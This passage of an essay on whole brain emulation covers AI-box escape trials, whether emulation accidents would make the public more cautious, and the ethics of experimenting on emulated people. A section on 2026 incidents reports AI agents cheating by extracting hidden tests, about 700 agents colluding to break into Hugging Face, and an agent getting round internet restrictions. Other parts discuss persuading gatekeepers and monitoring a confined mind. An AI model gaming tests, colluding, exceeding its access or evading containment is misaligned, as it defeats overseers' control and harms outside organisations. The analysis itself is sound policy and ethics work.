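In practice an escape would be weaker evidence than this, because the inequality might be false. A gatekeeper may release an emulated person because imprisoning a person seems wrong, but have no such objection to confining an AI. Researchers could partly address this by not telling gatekeepers which kind of prisoner they had. Persuasiveness also doesn't depend only on general ability. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, with nearly 77,000 participants, which found that very small models can be trained to persuade as well as huge ones. An AI could be far better than people at mathematics and only slightly better at persuading a gatekeeper to release it. It could also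 be dangerously persuasive long before it was superhuman at anything else, so a box that holds a clever person might not hold a mediocre AI trained to persuade.

Failures to escape do put an upper limit on the release rate for the pairing that researchers test. If no prisoner gets out in $n$ independent trials, the upper limit $r$ at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-r)^n = 0.05$, which gives about 1% for 300 trials. The table also gives the chance of at least one release in a year of daily conversations if the true rate were that high. The costs use the sceptic's prices and assume two subjective hours per trial, with both the prisoner and the gatekeeper running at five times human speed.

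| Trials without a release | Highest plausible release rate | Chance of a release within a year at that rate | Cost of the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Nearly 100% | \$1 million |
| 300 | 1% | 97% | \$10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 31% | \$96 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4% | \$960 million |

So even after 300 failed escape attempts in a row, the box might well not last a year. The limit also applies only to that gatekeeper and prisoner, so the count starts again from zero if the project hires another gatekeeper or the prisoner learns something new.

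## How small emulation accidents could change public caution about AI

If an emulated person escaped containment, the damage might be small, because an emulation on existing chips would think at most a few times faster than other people and would need thousands more chips to make even one copy of itself. The accident might do some good if it frightened governments into taking precautions against more dangerous AI before anyone built it.

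It is hard to find anyone who has argued that small emulation accidents could make the public more cautious about AI. The participants in the 2011 workshop used timing as their tiebreaker, and Eckersley and Sandberg favour early emulation because slow computers would make its effects gradual. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a general argument that a small catastrophe can work like an inoculation, but neither endorses it nor applies it to emulation. Sandberg came closer at a 2019 workshop, though he was talking about AI rather than emulated people. According to Wiley, he said the worst case would be AI that works reasonably well until it suddenly becomes dangerous, when it is too late to avoid the danger, and that he would rather face the dangers earlier, while they are manageable.

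A commenter in *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, proposed the more indirect plan of making visible progress in robotics. Robotics is fairly safe but matches what the public fears about AI, so this progress might make people take AI risk more seriously. But the commenter warned that wider awareness might also attract more small AI projects whose developers care less about safety.

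80,000 Hours expects a gentler warning than an accident, because researchers will very likely emulate simple animals such as worms before they emulate people. Those early emulations would give society time to prepare for human emulation, but emulating a harmless worm wouldn't make anyone more afraid of AI.

### Three possible accidents

An emulated engineer whose simulated plasticity is slightly wrong might pass every test, work well for five months, and then become convinced that his colleagues mean to delete him. He might then take control of a laboratory robot and break a technician's arm. People could blame the software, the scan, the way the company treated him, or the character of the man he was copied from.

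A thief might steal an emulated person and put copies to work. In the early years this would be slow. If the saved state takes up at least one petabyte, as the sceptic's hardware estimates imply, then copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take

$$\frac{8\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}}{10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}} = 8\times10^{5}\ \text{seconds} \approx 9\ \text{days}.$$

The thief would then need at least 10,000 AI chips to run the emulation. Wong (2024), in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, argues that an emulated villain would "light up like a beacon" because it would use so much power and buy so much hardware. A thief would be easy to notice for the same reasons. The most likely thief is therefore a government or a large company, and the public would probably regard the theft as espionage or kidnapping.

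An emulated person might also talk a gatekeeper into opening an internet connection. She couldn't quickly move to another machine, for the same reason a thief couldn't quickly steal her. But she could break into other computers from where she was, or ask a newspaper for help, in which case many readers would take her side.

### From the accident to the law

These accidents can make people more careful with AI only if the public hears about them. A theft or an escape would probably become news because outsiders would be involved. But the company could keep the engineer's breakdown quiet by paying the technician.

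People then have to decide what the accident means. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand its significance, and that the default result is confusion. That seems right for emulation accidents, since even the word "emulation" would need explaining.

A convincing explanation of the cause would help. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the Apollo 1 fire as an accident that engineers learned from. The fire killed the whole crew, but NASA was close enough to a working rocket to find out exactly what had gone wrong, and six of the seven Apollo missions it later sent to land on the moon did so. Nobody understands a brain that well, so investigators might never agree on why the engineer attacked the technician.

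Finally, governments need time to act. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reports a suggestion that regulation may require an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the possibility of AGI obvious to the public and to policymakers. But AGI might follow soon afterwards, and arms control treaties take much longer to negotiate. The United States responded to the real Sputnik in 1957 by speeding up its own space programme. An escaped emulated person could prompt a similar response by proving to every government that emulation works.

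### Four ways the public could react

The argument that small emulation accidents could be useful works only if they make people more cautious about all advanced AI. People might reason that if software with human values can go this badly wrong, software without them could do worse. That reasoning is sound, and a legislature could act on it by requiring a licence for any system above a certain level of ability, whether or not it is an emulation.

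A contained accident might instead reassure people. If staff shut the emulated engineer down within an hour, the company will say that its safeguards worked. The safeguards will have worked, but only against somebody no cleverer than the staff. Sotala and Yampolskiy make a similar point about AI progress, which could look gradual for ten years and create a false sense of security before a hardware breakthrough makes it sudden.

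An accident might also make people cautious about emulation alone. In 2018, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues studied what makes people approve or disapprove of uploading a mind. People who were more easily disgusted, particularly about sex, and people who cared more about moral purity disapproved more, while people who knew a lot of science fiction approved more. It made no difference whether the mind went into a computer, an android or an artificial brain, because people were judging the transfer itself. Someone who objects to the transfer itself will probably want to ban uploading after an accident, and may not think about AI built from scratch. Such a ban would help AI built from scratch arrive first.

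Finally, the accident might divide people along party lines. In later work, Laakasuo found that belief in an afterlife also predicts attitudes to uploading, and in many countries religion already helps divide the parties. Such a split can happen even when the harm is enormous. *What is a "warning shot"?* suggests that the Covid-19 pandemic could count as a warning about biological risks, but Americans soon split by party over masks and vaccines.

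The table uses invented percentages to compare two of these reactions.

| Step | Caution about all advanced AI | Caution about emulation alone |
|---|---|---|
| The accident becomes major news | 80% | 80% |
| Most people blame this kind of technology | 30% | 50% |
| A binding law follows | 30% | 60% |
| The law survives until dangerous AI is possible | 50% | 70% |
| All four happen | 3.6% | 17% |

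The numbers are guesses, but the difference in the last three rows has a good reason. The few people who work on emulation have very little money to fight a ban, while AI companies have a lot. Many of those companies' customers would also object to a law that slowed AI down.

### Three Mile Island and Jesse Gelsinger

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident exposed the two million people living nearby to less radiation, on average, than a chest X-ray. Even so, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979, according to polls by CBS News and *The New York Times*. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a dangerous fault at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident, so many people already had a story that seemed to explain it.

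After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year, and within nine months the industry had set up an institute to inspect its own plants. A minor accident can therefore make a country much more cautious. But American utilities had ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, so the industry was in trouble well before the accident. And France still built dozens of reactors in the 1980s.

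The caution was also about nuclear power, not dangerous ways of making electricity in general. In 1985, under pressure from stricter safety regulation, the Tennessee Valley Authority shut down two nuclear plants. The economist Edson Severnini reported in 2017 that coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity, that air pollution rose around them, and that babies born in the worst affected places seem to have weighed less as a result. A ban on emulation that left other AI alone could do harm in the same way.

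Jesse Gelsinger died at 18 on 17 September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a virus carrying a gene that his liver lacked. His disease was mild, and he had volunteered to help test the treatment's safety. In January 2000, the Food and Drug Administration suspended all human trials at the institute that ran the study. His father testified before the Senate the following month.

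After his death, the National Institutes of Health asked about other trials that used the same type of virus and learned of 691 serious adverse events. The rules required prompt reporting, but researchers had promptly reported only 39 of them. Regulators then tightened monitoring, and many researchers switched to a safer type of virus. Gene therapy recovered slowly, and the United States did not approve its first gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017.

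This response to the accident was useful, but it was limited to one field. In 2002, another group of American researchers announced that they had built a working poliovirus from DNA ordered by mail. The new rules for gene therapy patients didn't address this kind of work, although a home-made virus could threaten far more people than a failed treatment. In both precedents, people became more careful with the technology that had gone wrong, but not with a neighbouring technology that was at least as dangerous.

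### The AI agent incidents of 2026

Accidents with AI itself are more direct evidence. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) repeatedly accessed outside systems without permission. Some safety commitments had been getting weaker before the summer of that year. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026).

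About a month before the largest incident, METR, which tests AI agents, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in its tests more often than any model it had measured before. The model sometimes cheated by extracting hidden tests. One commentator later called this behaviour a small version of the incident.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have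 been to learn how the evaluation scored them. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

The companies slowed down, though briefly at first. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its latest models' training, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). But on 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of cyber-security risk.

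A broader pause followed another incident on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that the company would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

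On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, September 2026). Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026).

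Governments did less. President Trump rejected new restrictions, and Axios summed up his position in the headline *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026). On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). The United States and China did agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). In Britain, a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI law on 14 September, a week after a government update that listed no bill on the most advanced AI.

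Some of the official activity might have happened anyway. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the leading AI companies, but *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. OpenAI was also cautious because it was about to release a model it considered unusually dangerous.

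Many Americans were worried about AI before the incidents. In a Pew survey from June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. In a Gallup poll that spring, 80%, including large majorities of both main parties, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Neither pollster seems to have published a repeat of its question since July 2026, so we don't know how much the incidents changed public opinion. But with 80% already in favor of safety rules, a lack of public support was probably not what held the federal government back.

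The most common of the four reactions to the incidents was caution about advanced AI in general, which was much stronger at the companies than in the White House. There was little sign of a split along party lines. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI while a Republican president was refusing to restrict it.

Repetition also seems to have helped. OpenAI responded more strongly in September than in August, although people often worry that repeated incidents stop being news. A series of small incidents may therefore persuade more people than a single large one. It is too early to judge the effect on legislation. The incidents became public less than three months ago, and the presidential commission on Three Mile Island took seven months to report.

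### What a milder accident with a human-like mind would add

An emulation accident would probably do less to increase caution about AI than the incidents of 2026 did. An attack by AI agents was obviously relevant to AI, and the companies whose agents caused the trouble were also building more powerful systems. Even so, the American government had adopted no binding restriction by early October. If an emulated engineer broke someone's arm, AI companies could reasonably say that their own systems were nothing like him.

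An accident involving a human-like mind would be a more effective warning in one respect, because people care more about individuals than about software. Gelsinger's father told senators about his son, and an emulated person could testify about what went wrong. But the testimony would most likely lead to laws about how companies treat emulated people. Listeners might well conclude that anyone in that situation would have snapped, and that the accident had nothing to do with AI.

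If human emulation is decades away, the accident would also come after the public had lived through many more AI incidents, so it would add little to their caution. The main exception is a long pause in AI development. After 20 quiet years, people might have forgotten why the pause existed, and an accident with an emulated person might remind them. It might also turn them against emulation research, which some supporters of the pause would be counting on to make use of the time.

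The field could make a hostile reaction more likely by promising too much. Wong says that a whole brain emulation will not take over or destroy the world "with almost a 100% certainty". He may well be right, and an accident that broke someone's arm wouldn't contradict him. But people who remember his reassuring tone better than his exact claim would feel misled.

A small emulation accident is more likely to lead to restrictions on emulation than to make people more careful with other AI. The possibility that an accident would increase caution is therefore no reason to build emulations sooner.

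### Whether it is wrong to count on harm

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that hoping for a disaster to make safety work easier is callous and distracts people from preventing one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* analyses how likely a warning is to succeed, but also argues that the case for halting the most advanced AI is already strong. If so, governments should act without waiting for people to get hurt.

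Safety researchers can plan for emulation accidents without wanting them, as a fire brigade plans for fires. But anyone who speeds up emulation because its accidents would be instructive is counting on injuries to people who never agreed to be harmed for that purpose, such as the technician and the engineer whose mind was failing.

Such a plan would also probably defeat itself. A laboratory that thinks accidents are useful has less reason to prevent them, and if people found out, they would have good reason to distrust every later warning from the same source. Exaggerating a harmless incident similarly damages trust. Several people in AI safety worry that their field can raise only so many alarms before the public stops listening.

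*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives an example of a warning that hurt nobody. Its author knew that a habit was unhealthy but felt fine and ignored the risk. A few months later, a routine blood test at work gave a bad result, and the author changed almost immediately. Airlines similarly collect reports of near misses. An emulation project could publish its own near misses and let outsiders inspect its records before anyone is hurt.

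If an accident happened anyway, engineers might learn more from it than politicians would. Some people in AI safety think this is the main value of accidents, since a real failure gives engineers something to study in detail. Air-crash investigators have to work from wreckage and recordings, but with an emulation, investigators could replay the emulated engineer's last days from a saved state until they found what caused his breakdown, although each replay would put him through it again.

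## Whether such experiments on emulated people are permissible

Replaying the emulated engineer's breakdown is useful only if each replay closely resembles the original, and in that case he is probably just as frightened every time. Most of the proposed experiments have the same problem. The more an emulation resembles a person, the more researchers can learn from it, and the stronger its claim to be treated as a person. A laboratory that relies on this resemblance for its results can't also claim that the emulation is too unlike a person to be asked for permission.

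### Doubts about consciousness

An emulation might behave exactly like a person but feel nothing, in which case experiments on its behaviour would be informative and hurt nobody. Most supporters of emulation reject this possibility because they accept functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system's parts work together rather than on what they are made of.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports that the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts whether emulations would be conscious, because consciousness might depend on how neurons pass information between electrical and chemical forms, and so on the brain's particular material. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* draws a related distinction between a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, and a duplicate, which has the same relevant physical properties and causal processes. A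 program running on ordinary chips would presumably be a simulation in this sense, however well it matched the person's behaviour.

The doubters may be right, but a laboratory would have to be very confident that they are. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think it reasonable to give a human emulation at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They also think it unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1% chance that its interests matter as much as a human's. Even a 1% risk is far higher than people accept from airlines or drinks companies.

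Suppose researchers run 1,000 trials in which they lead an emulated woman to believe that her son has died. If there is a 1% chance that she can suffer, the expected number of bereavements is ten. But she can suffer either in all of the trials or in none, so there is a 99% chance that nobody suffers and a 1% chance that the laboratory has caused a thousand bereavements. Some philosophers also think that desires or agency are enough for moral interests, in which case even proof that she felt nothing wouldn't show that she had no such interests.

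Asking an emulated person whether she is conscious wouldn't settle the question. A faithful copy of someone who believes she is conscious will say that she is, whether or not it's true. A respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for later revival, similarly argues that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, still express enthusiasm.

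### Animals, damaged copies and backups

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, gave the first broad survey of these problems. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. According to BioEdge, he would assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* adds that he would make an exception given evidence against this, such as electrical activity quite unlike the animal's.

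The question will arise first for animals, because researchers expect to emulate fruit flies and zebrafish long before people. Laboratory rules place few restrictions on work with invertebrates such as flies, but more on work with vertebrates, which include zebrafish and the mice that would follow. Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers by leaving out the signals that correspond to pain. This would spare a mouse pain in a memory test, but it would not work in studies of how pain affects learning, and it would not prevent fear.

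Scanning a human brain to emulate it would probably destroy the brain, which Sandberg compares to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success, according to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. A flawed scan could produce a brain-damaged person whom the researchers would have a duty to look after. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, a report of one of his talks, adds that such early emulations might feel their deficits and would have nobody to represent them on ethics committees.

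A project that expects ten failures should therefore plan to care for ten patients. At the sceptic's price of \$40,000 an hour for 20,000 chips, running one patient continuously would cost about \$350 million a year. Storing the patient's saved state would cost \$200,000 to \$700,000 at the cloud prices used earlier for brain images. Laboratories would therefore be strongly tempted to pause these patients and not restart them.

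Whether it is wrong to pause or delete an emulation depends on what makes death bad. Live Science quotes Sandberg as saying that death is bad because it may involve suffering and always stops experience and identity irreversibly. A pause stops them reversibly, but only if someone eventually restarts the emulation. Deleting the last copy is irreversible. Deleting a running emulation and restoring it from a backup falls in between. Sandberg calls this a "partial death" because the person loses only the memories formed since the backup.

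How much is lost then matters a great deal. Losing an hour is like being a sedated patient who talks to the surgeon and remembers nothing afterwards, while losing a 20-year term as an emulated researcher is much closer to dying. Some writers hold that identity consists mainly of memories, so deleting a copy may be permissible if its memories persist. This argument doesn't justify restarting an experiment, because the purpose of a restart is to remove the memory of the previous trial.

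*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, offers a different reason to think that deleting an emulation might not be equivalent to killing a person. He explores the idea that human behaviour depends partly on quantum states in the brain that are physically impossible to copy perfectly. If so, a biological person is irreplaceable in a way that a backed-up program isn't, and we could treat the two differently without first deciding whether the program is conscious. But this argument applies to deletion and doesn't excuse causing pain, because a painful trial still happened even if the person is later restored from a backup.

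### Emma the emulation

Bradley and Saad examine the conflict between safety and decent treatment through an imagined case set in 2080. A company called OpenMind scans thousands of volunteers and builds an emulation, Emma, from averages of their brains. Her mind is incoherent at first, so the company adjusts it by trial and error for the equivalent of millions of years until she can think as well as a normal adult. It then begins making her safe.

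| What the company does to Emma | Why it does so | The wrong, if she were human |
|---|---|---|
| Stages false escapes into the real world | To see what she would do if free | Deception |
| Erases her memories and alters her after bad choices | To remove unwanted goals | Brainwashing |
| Makes her feel fear when she has forbidden thoughts, and puts her through bereavement | To shape her goals and check that they hold under stress | Infliction of suffering |
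| Monitors her thoughts, usually without her knowledge | To catch false loyalty | Surveillance |
| Keeps her in a sealed laboratory | To prevent escape | Confinement |
| Holds back her abilities and makes her averse to examining her own values | To limit the harm she could do | Stunting |
| Deletes unwanted copies | To keep only the safe ones | Destruction |

The company also commits three wrongs that don't come from any single test. It creates Emma for its own purposes while foreseeing what it will do to her, makes her work without fair pay, and gives her no vote, property or right to make contracts. Bradley and Saad add the "meta-challenge" of showing that no other serious wrongs have gone unnoticed. Emma's mind developed so strangely that she might suffer in ways people can't imagine.

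They claim that anyone who creates a being like Emma has to avoid or justify every one of these wrongs, and that this creates a strong presumption against going ahead. They don't claim that her story is typical or that ethical alignment is impossible.

The experiments in the story are unrealistically large for foreseeable hardware, but even a single staged bereavement would need justifying. One stage of testing fits about 10 million subjective years into just under two years of clock time. At a speed-up of 5, that would require roughly a million copies running at once on 20 billion chips, about 500 times the number forecast for the whole world at the end of 2026.

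A more important difference is that Emma is not a copy of anyone. Her makers have to give her values, whereas an accurate emulation of one adult would already have the values that person acquired by living an ordinary life. Supporters of emulated researchers could therefore avoid the long incoherent stage and most of the brainwashing. They would still need deception, surveillance, confinement and deletion for many of the experiments they have in mind.

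### Replies on the company's behalf

The company might say that Emma's life is good for her overall, especially if it gives her plenty of pleasure to make up for the tests. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, since most shoppers already prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that lived happily. They also deny that a benefit cancels a wrong, and quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle him to punch her on the nose. And pleasure given to one copy can't compensate another. This is a particular problem for restarted experiments, because the copy that suffers may be deleted before any reward is given.

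Another reply is that treating Emma well would be worse for everyone, because a less scrupulous rival would win the race or an unsafe emulation would overpower humanity. Bradley and Saad answer that people have often excused atrocities this way, and that companies create the race by acting on their fear of it. Their answer is less convincing if an experiment would prevent a catastrophe, since many people would then accept some harm to one subject. But the laboratory would have to show that no gentler experiment could answer the question. Researchers studying persuasion by a confined AI, for example, could learn a good deal from paid biological volunteers who are free to leave.

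The company can't easily claim self-defence either. Emma is harmless during much of her development, and any danger she poses later exists because the company made her.

The laboratory might instead design Emma to welcome her treatment. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft built so that its greatest desire is to dive into the Sun and report what it finds. Bradley and Saad reply that Emma's makers can't install such wishes at the start, so they would have to manipulate her for years before she approved of the manipulation. Bradley and Saad also think a person should have the chance to examine and change her own values. An emulated volunteer would avoid the first problem, because the donor was willing before the laboratory had any power over that willingness.

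### Consent by donors and copies

A donor can agree to be scanned, but it's less clear that they can agree to what happens to their copies. The philosopher Derek Parfit, quoted in Kent's *Replication Ethics* (2019), thought that someone duplicated in this way is neither of the resulting people, although each has what matters in ordinary survival. If Parfit is right, a donor who agrees to experiments on their copies is consenting on behalf of other people.

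If the copy is the same person as the donor, the donor's consent is the copy's own, but the copy may have changed its mind since giving it. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, lets participants withdraw at any time, and an emulated person should have the same right. So the copy has to agree too, whether or not it is the same person as the donor.

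Withdrawing from an experiment is harder for an emulated person than for a patient, who can go home. The donor's body is gone, and the laboratory may own the only computers that can run the emulation. The emulated person would then fit Chomanski's definition of someone vulnerable, who needs something that only one other party can supply and is free to withhold. He argues that creating such a person can be permissible if institutions can be relied on to prevent abuse, and he prefers several competing institutions to a central one. An independent organisation could hold each volunteer's saved state and enough money to run it, so that volunteers who refused an experiment wouldn't depend on the laboratory to keep running.

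Restarting creates a problem that no medical code had to consider. Suppose a copy refuses to continue, and the researchers restore it to a state an hour earlier and ask again in a friendlier way. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting a yes, the chance of at least one yes in 60 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{60} \approx 95\%.$$

Researchers could restart an emulation from the same saved state after each refusal until a copy agreed to the experiment. That copy would agree sincerely and remember no refusals, even if the person had said no about 19 times out of 20. Researchers should therefore treat a refusal as binding on every restart from that state, unless they tell the restored copy about the refusal and the reason for it. An outside body would need to keep a record of refusals, because the volunteer can't remember them.

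If researchers were open about restarting emulations, consent could also be better informed than it is in medicine. A copy that had completed a trial could describe it to another copy that hadn't started and advise it whether to take part, though the first copy to take part would have to decide without such advice.

Consent doesn't justify experiments that rely on deception. Bradley and Saad note that consent has to be informed, and that the standard should be higher when the treatment is risky and mainly benefits others, as when someone donates a kidney to a stranger. A volunteer could agree in general terms to be deceived at some point, but the more they know about the deception, the less researchers learn from the test. Consent also has to remain valid throughout the experiment. If the experiment changes the volunteer's personality, the consent they gave at the start may not apply to the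 person they have become.

### Whether repetition adds to the harm

Suppose a volunteer agrees to one unpleasant hour. Running that hour 1,000 times might be 1,000 times as bad as running it once, or no worse. Kent asks the corresponding question about good lives. In the example, Alice is 21 and terminally ill, but doctors can scan her brain and emulate the rest of her life in an isolated virtual world. They have enough computing power for $N$ lives, so they can either run Alice's life $N$ times identically or give one life each to $N$ different people.

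If every life has value $V$, both choices are worth $NV$, and copying Alice is cheaper because it needs only one scan. Kent finds this hard to accept. He distinguishes "replication inferiority", the intuition that the repeated lives are worth less than $N$ different ones, from "replication futility", the intuition that they are worth no more than a single life. One possible reason for futility is that identical computations may produce only one set of experiences, however many machines run them. Kent doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

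He also argues that tiny differences shouldn't change the answer. If a second identical life adds nothing, a second life in which one patch of red looks slightly different for a moment should add almost nothing.

Kent's intuition about similar lives concerns lives worth living and is much weaker for pain, so it gives a laboratory little reason to count 1,000 similar painful trials as one. Someone may not care whether a machine repeats their happiest year, yet care very much whether it repeats their torture. Kent also prefers different people for reasons of fairness, since Alice would otherwise get every life and nobody else would get any. When the trials are painful, fairness is a reason not to put one volunteer through all of them.

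Futility also wouldn't help the laboratory much. An identical run of an isolated program gives the same result, so researchers learn nothing from it. They have to vary the conversation, the task or the volunteer's state, and the more the runs differ, the less reason there is to count them as one experience. The exception is a set of runs that stay almost identical until the volunteer gives a different one-word answer at the end. The discount is therefore most plausible for short, mild tests, which are the easiest to justify without it.

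### Which uses might survive

Ordinary research work has the best chance of being permissible. An emulated AI researcher could know what the job is, be paid for it, talk to people outside and stop when they liked. If they resigned, the employer would have to pause them or keep them running, and could not replace them with an earlier copy who hadn't yet thought of resigning. This rules out much of the control that Salamon wanted from restarts. The first volunteers would still face a real risk of damage, so the project should try the method on animals first, though that raises moral problems of its own. Sandberg says "we don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses" in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*.

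Some short experiments might also be acceptable. Lying about a playing card harms nobody, and neither does answering one moral question in a hundred wordings, if the volunteer accepts losing a few minutes of memory each time. A frozen emulation seems safer because nothing can alter its character, but it would forget having agreed, so researchers would have to ask for its consent repeatedly. Replaying the engineer's breakdown could be justified if he agreed beforehand and the purpose was to find a treatment for him.

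An emulated gatekeeper has a fairly ordinary job if they are free to leave it, but using an emulated person as the prisoner is much harder to justify. A prisoner who sincerely wants to get out is a participant who wants to withdraw, and the gatekeeper's task is to refuse. The laboratory could give the prisoner a code word that ends the experiment at once, but then the prisoner would only be pretending to be captive, as Yudkowsky's opponents knew he was. A few hours of such pretence would be acceptable and might still show something about persuasion. Months of real confinement, repeated from the same saved state, would amount to imprisoning an innocent person many times.

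Tests of altered values are the hardest to defend. If most alterations do damage, as Shulman expects, a programme that tried thousands would create thousands of people who need care. Even a successful alteration may produce someone who wants to keep their new values. Restoring the original would then destroy a person who objects, but leaving the change in place would break the promise to restore the volunteer.

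Researchers could alter an AI model instead, as they already do, but that may raise the same ethical problem. Bradley and Saad also apply their argument to the near-term successors of today's models. Such a system is less likely than an emulated person to suffer in familiar ways, but if it can suffer at all, people would find it harder to recognise what hurts it.
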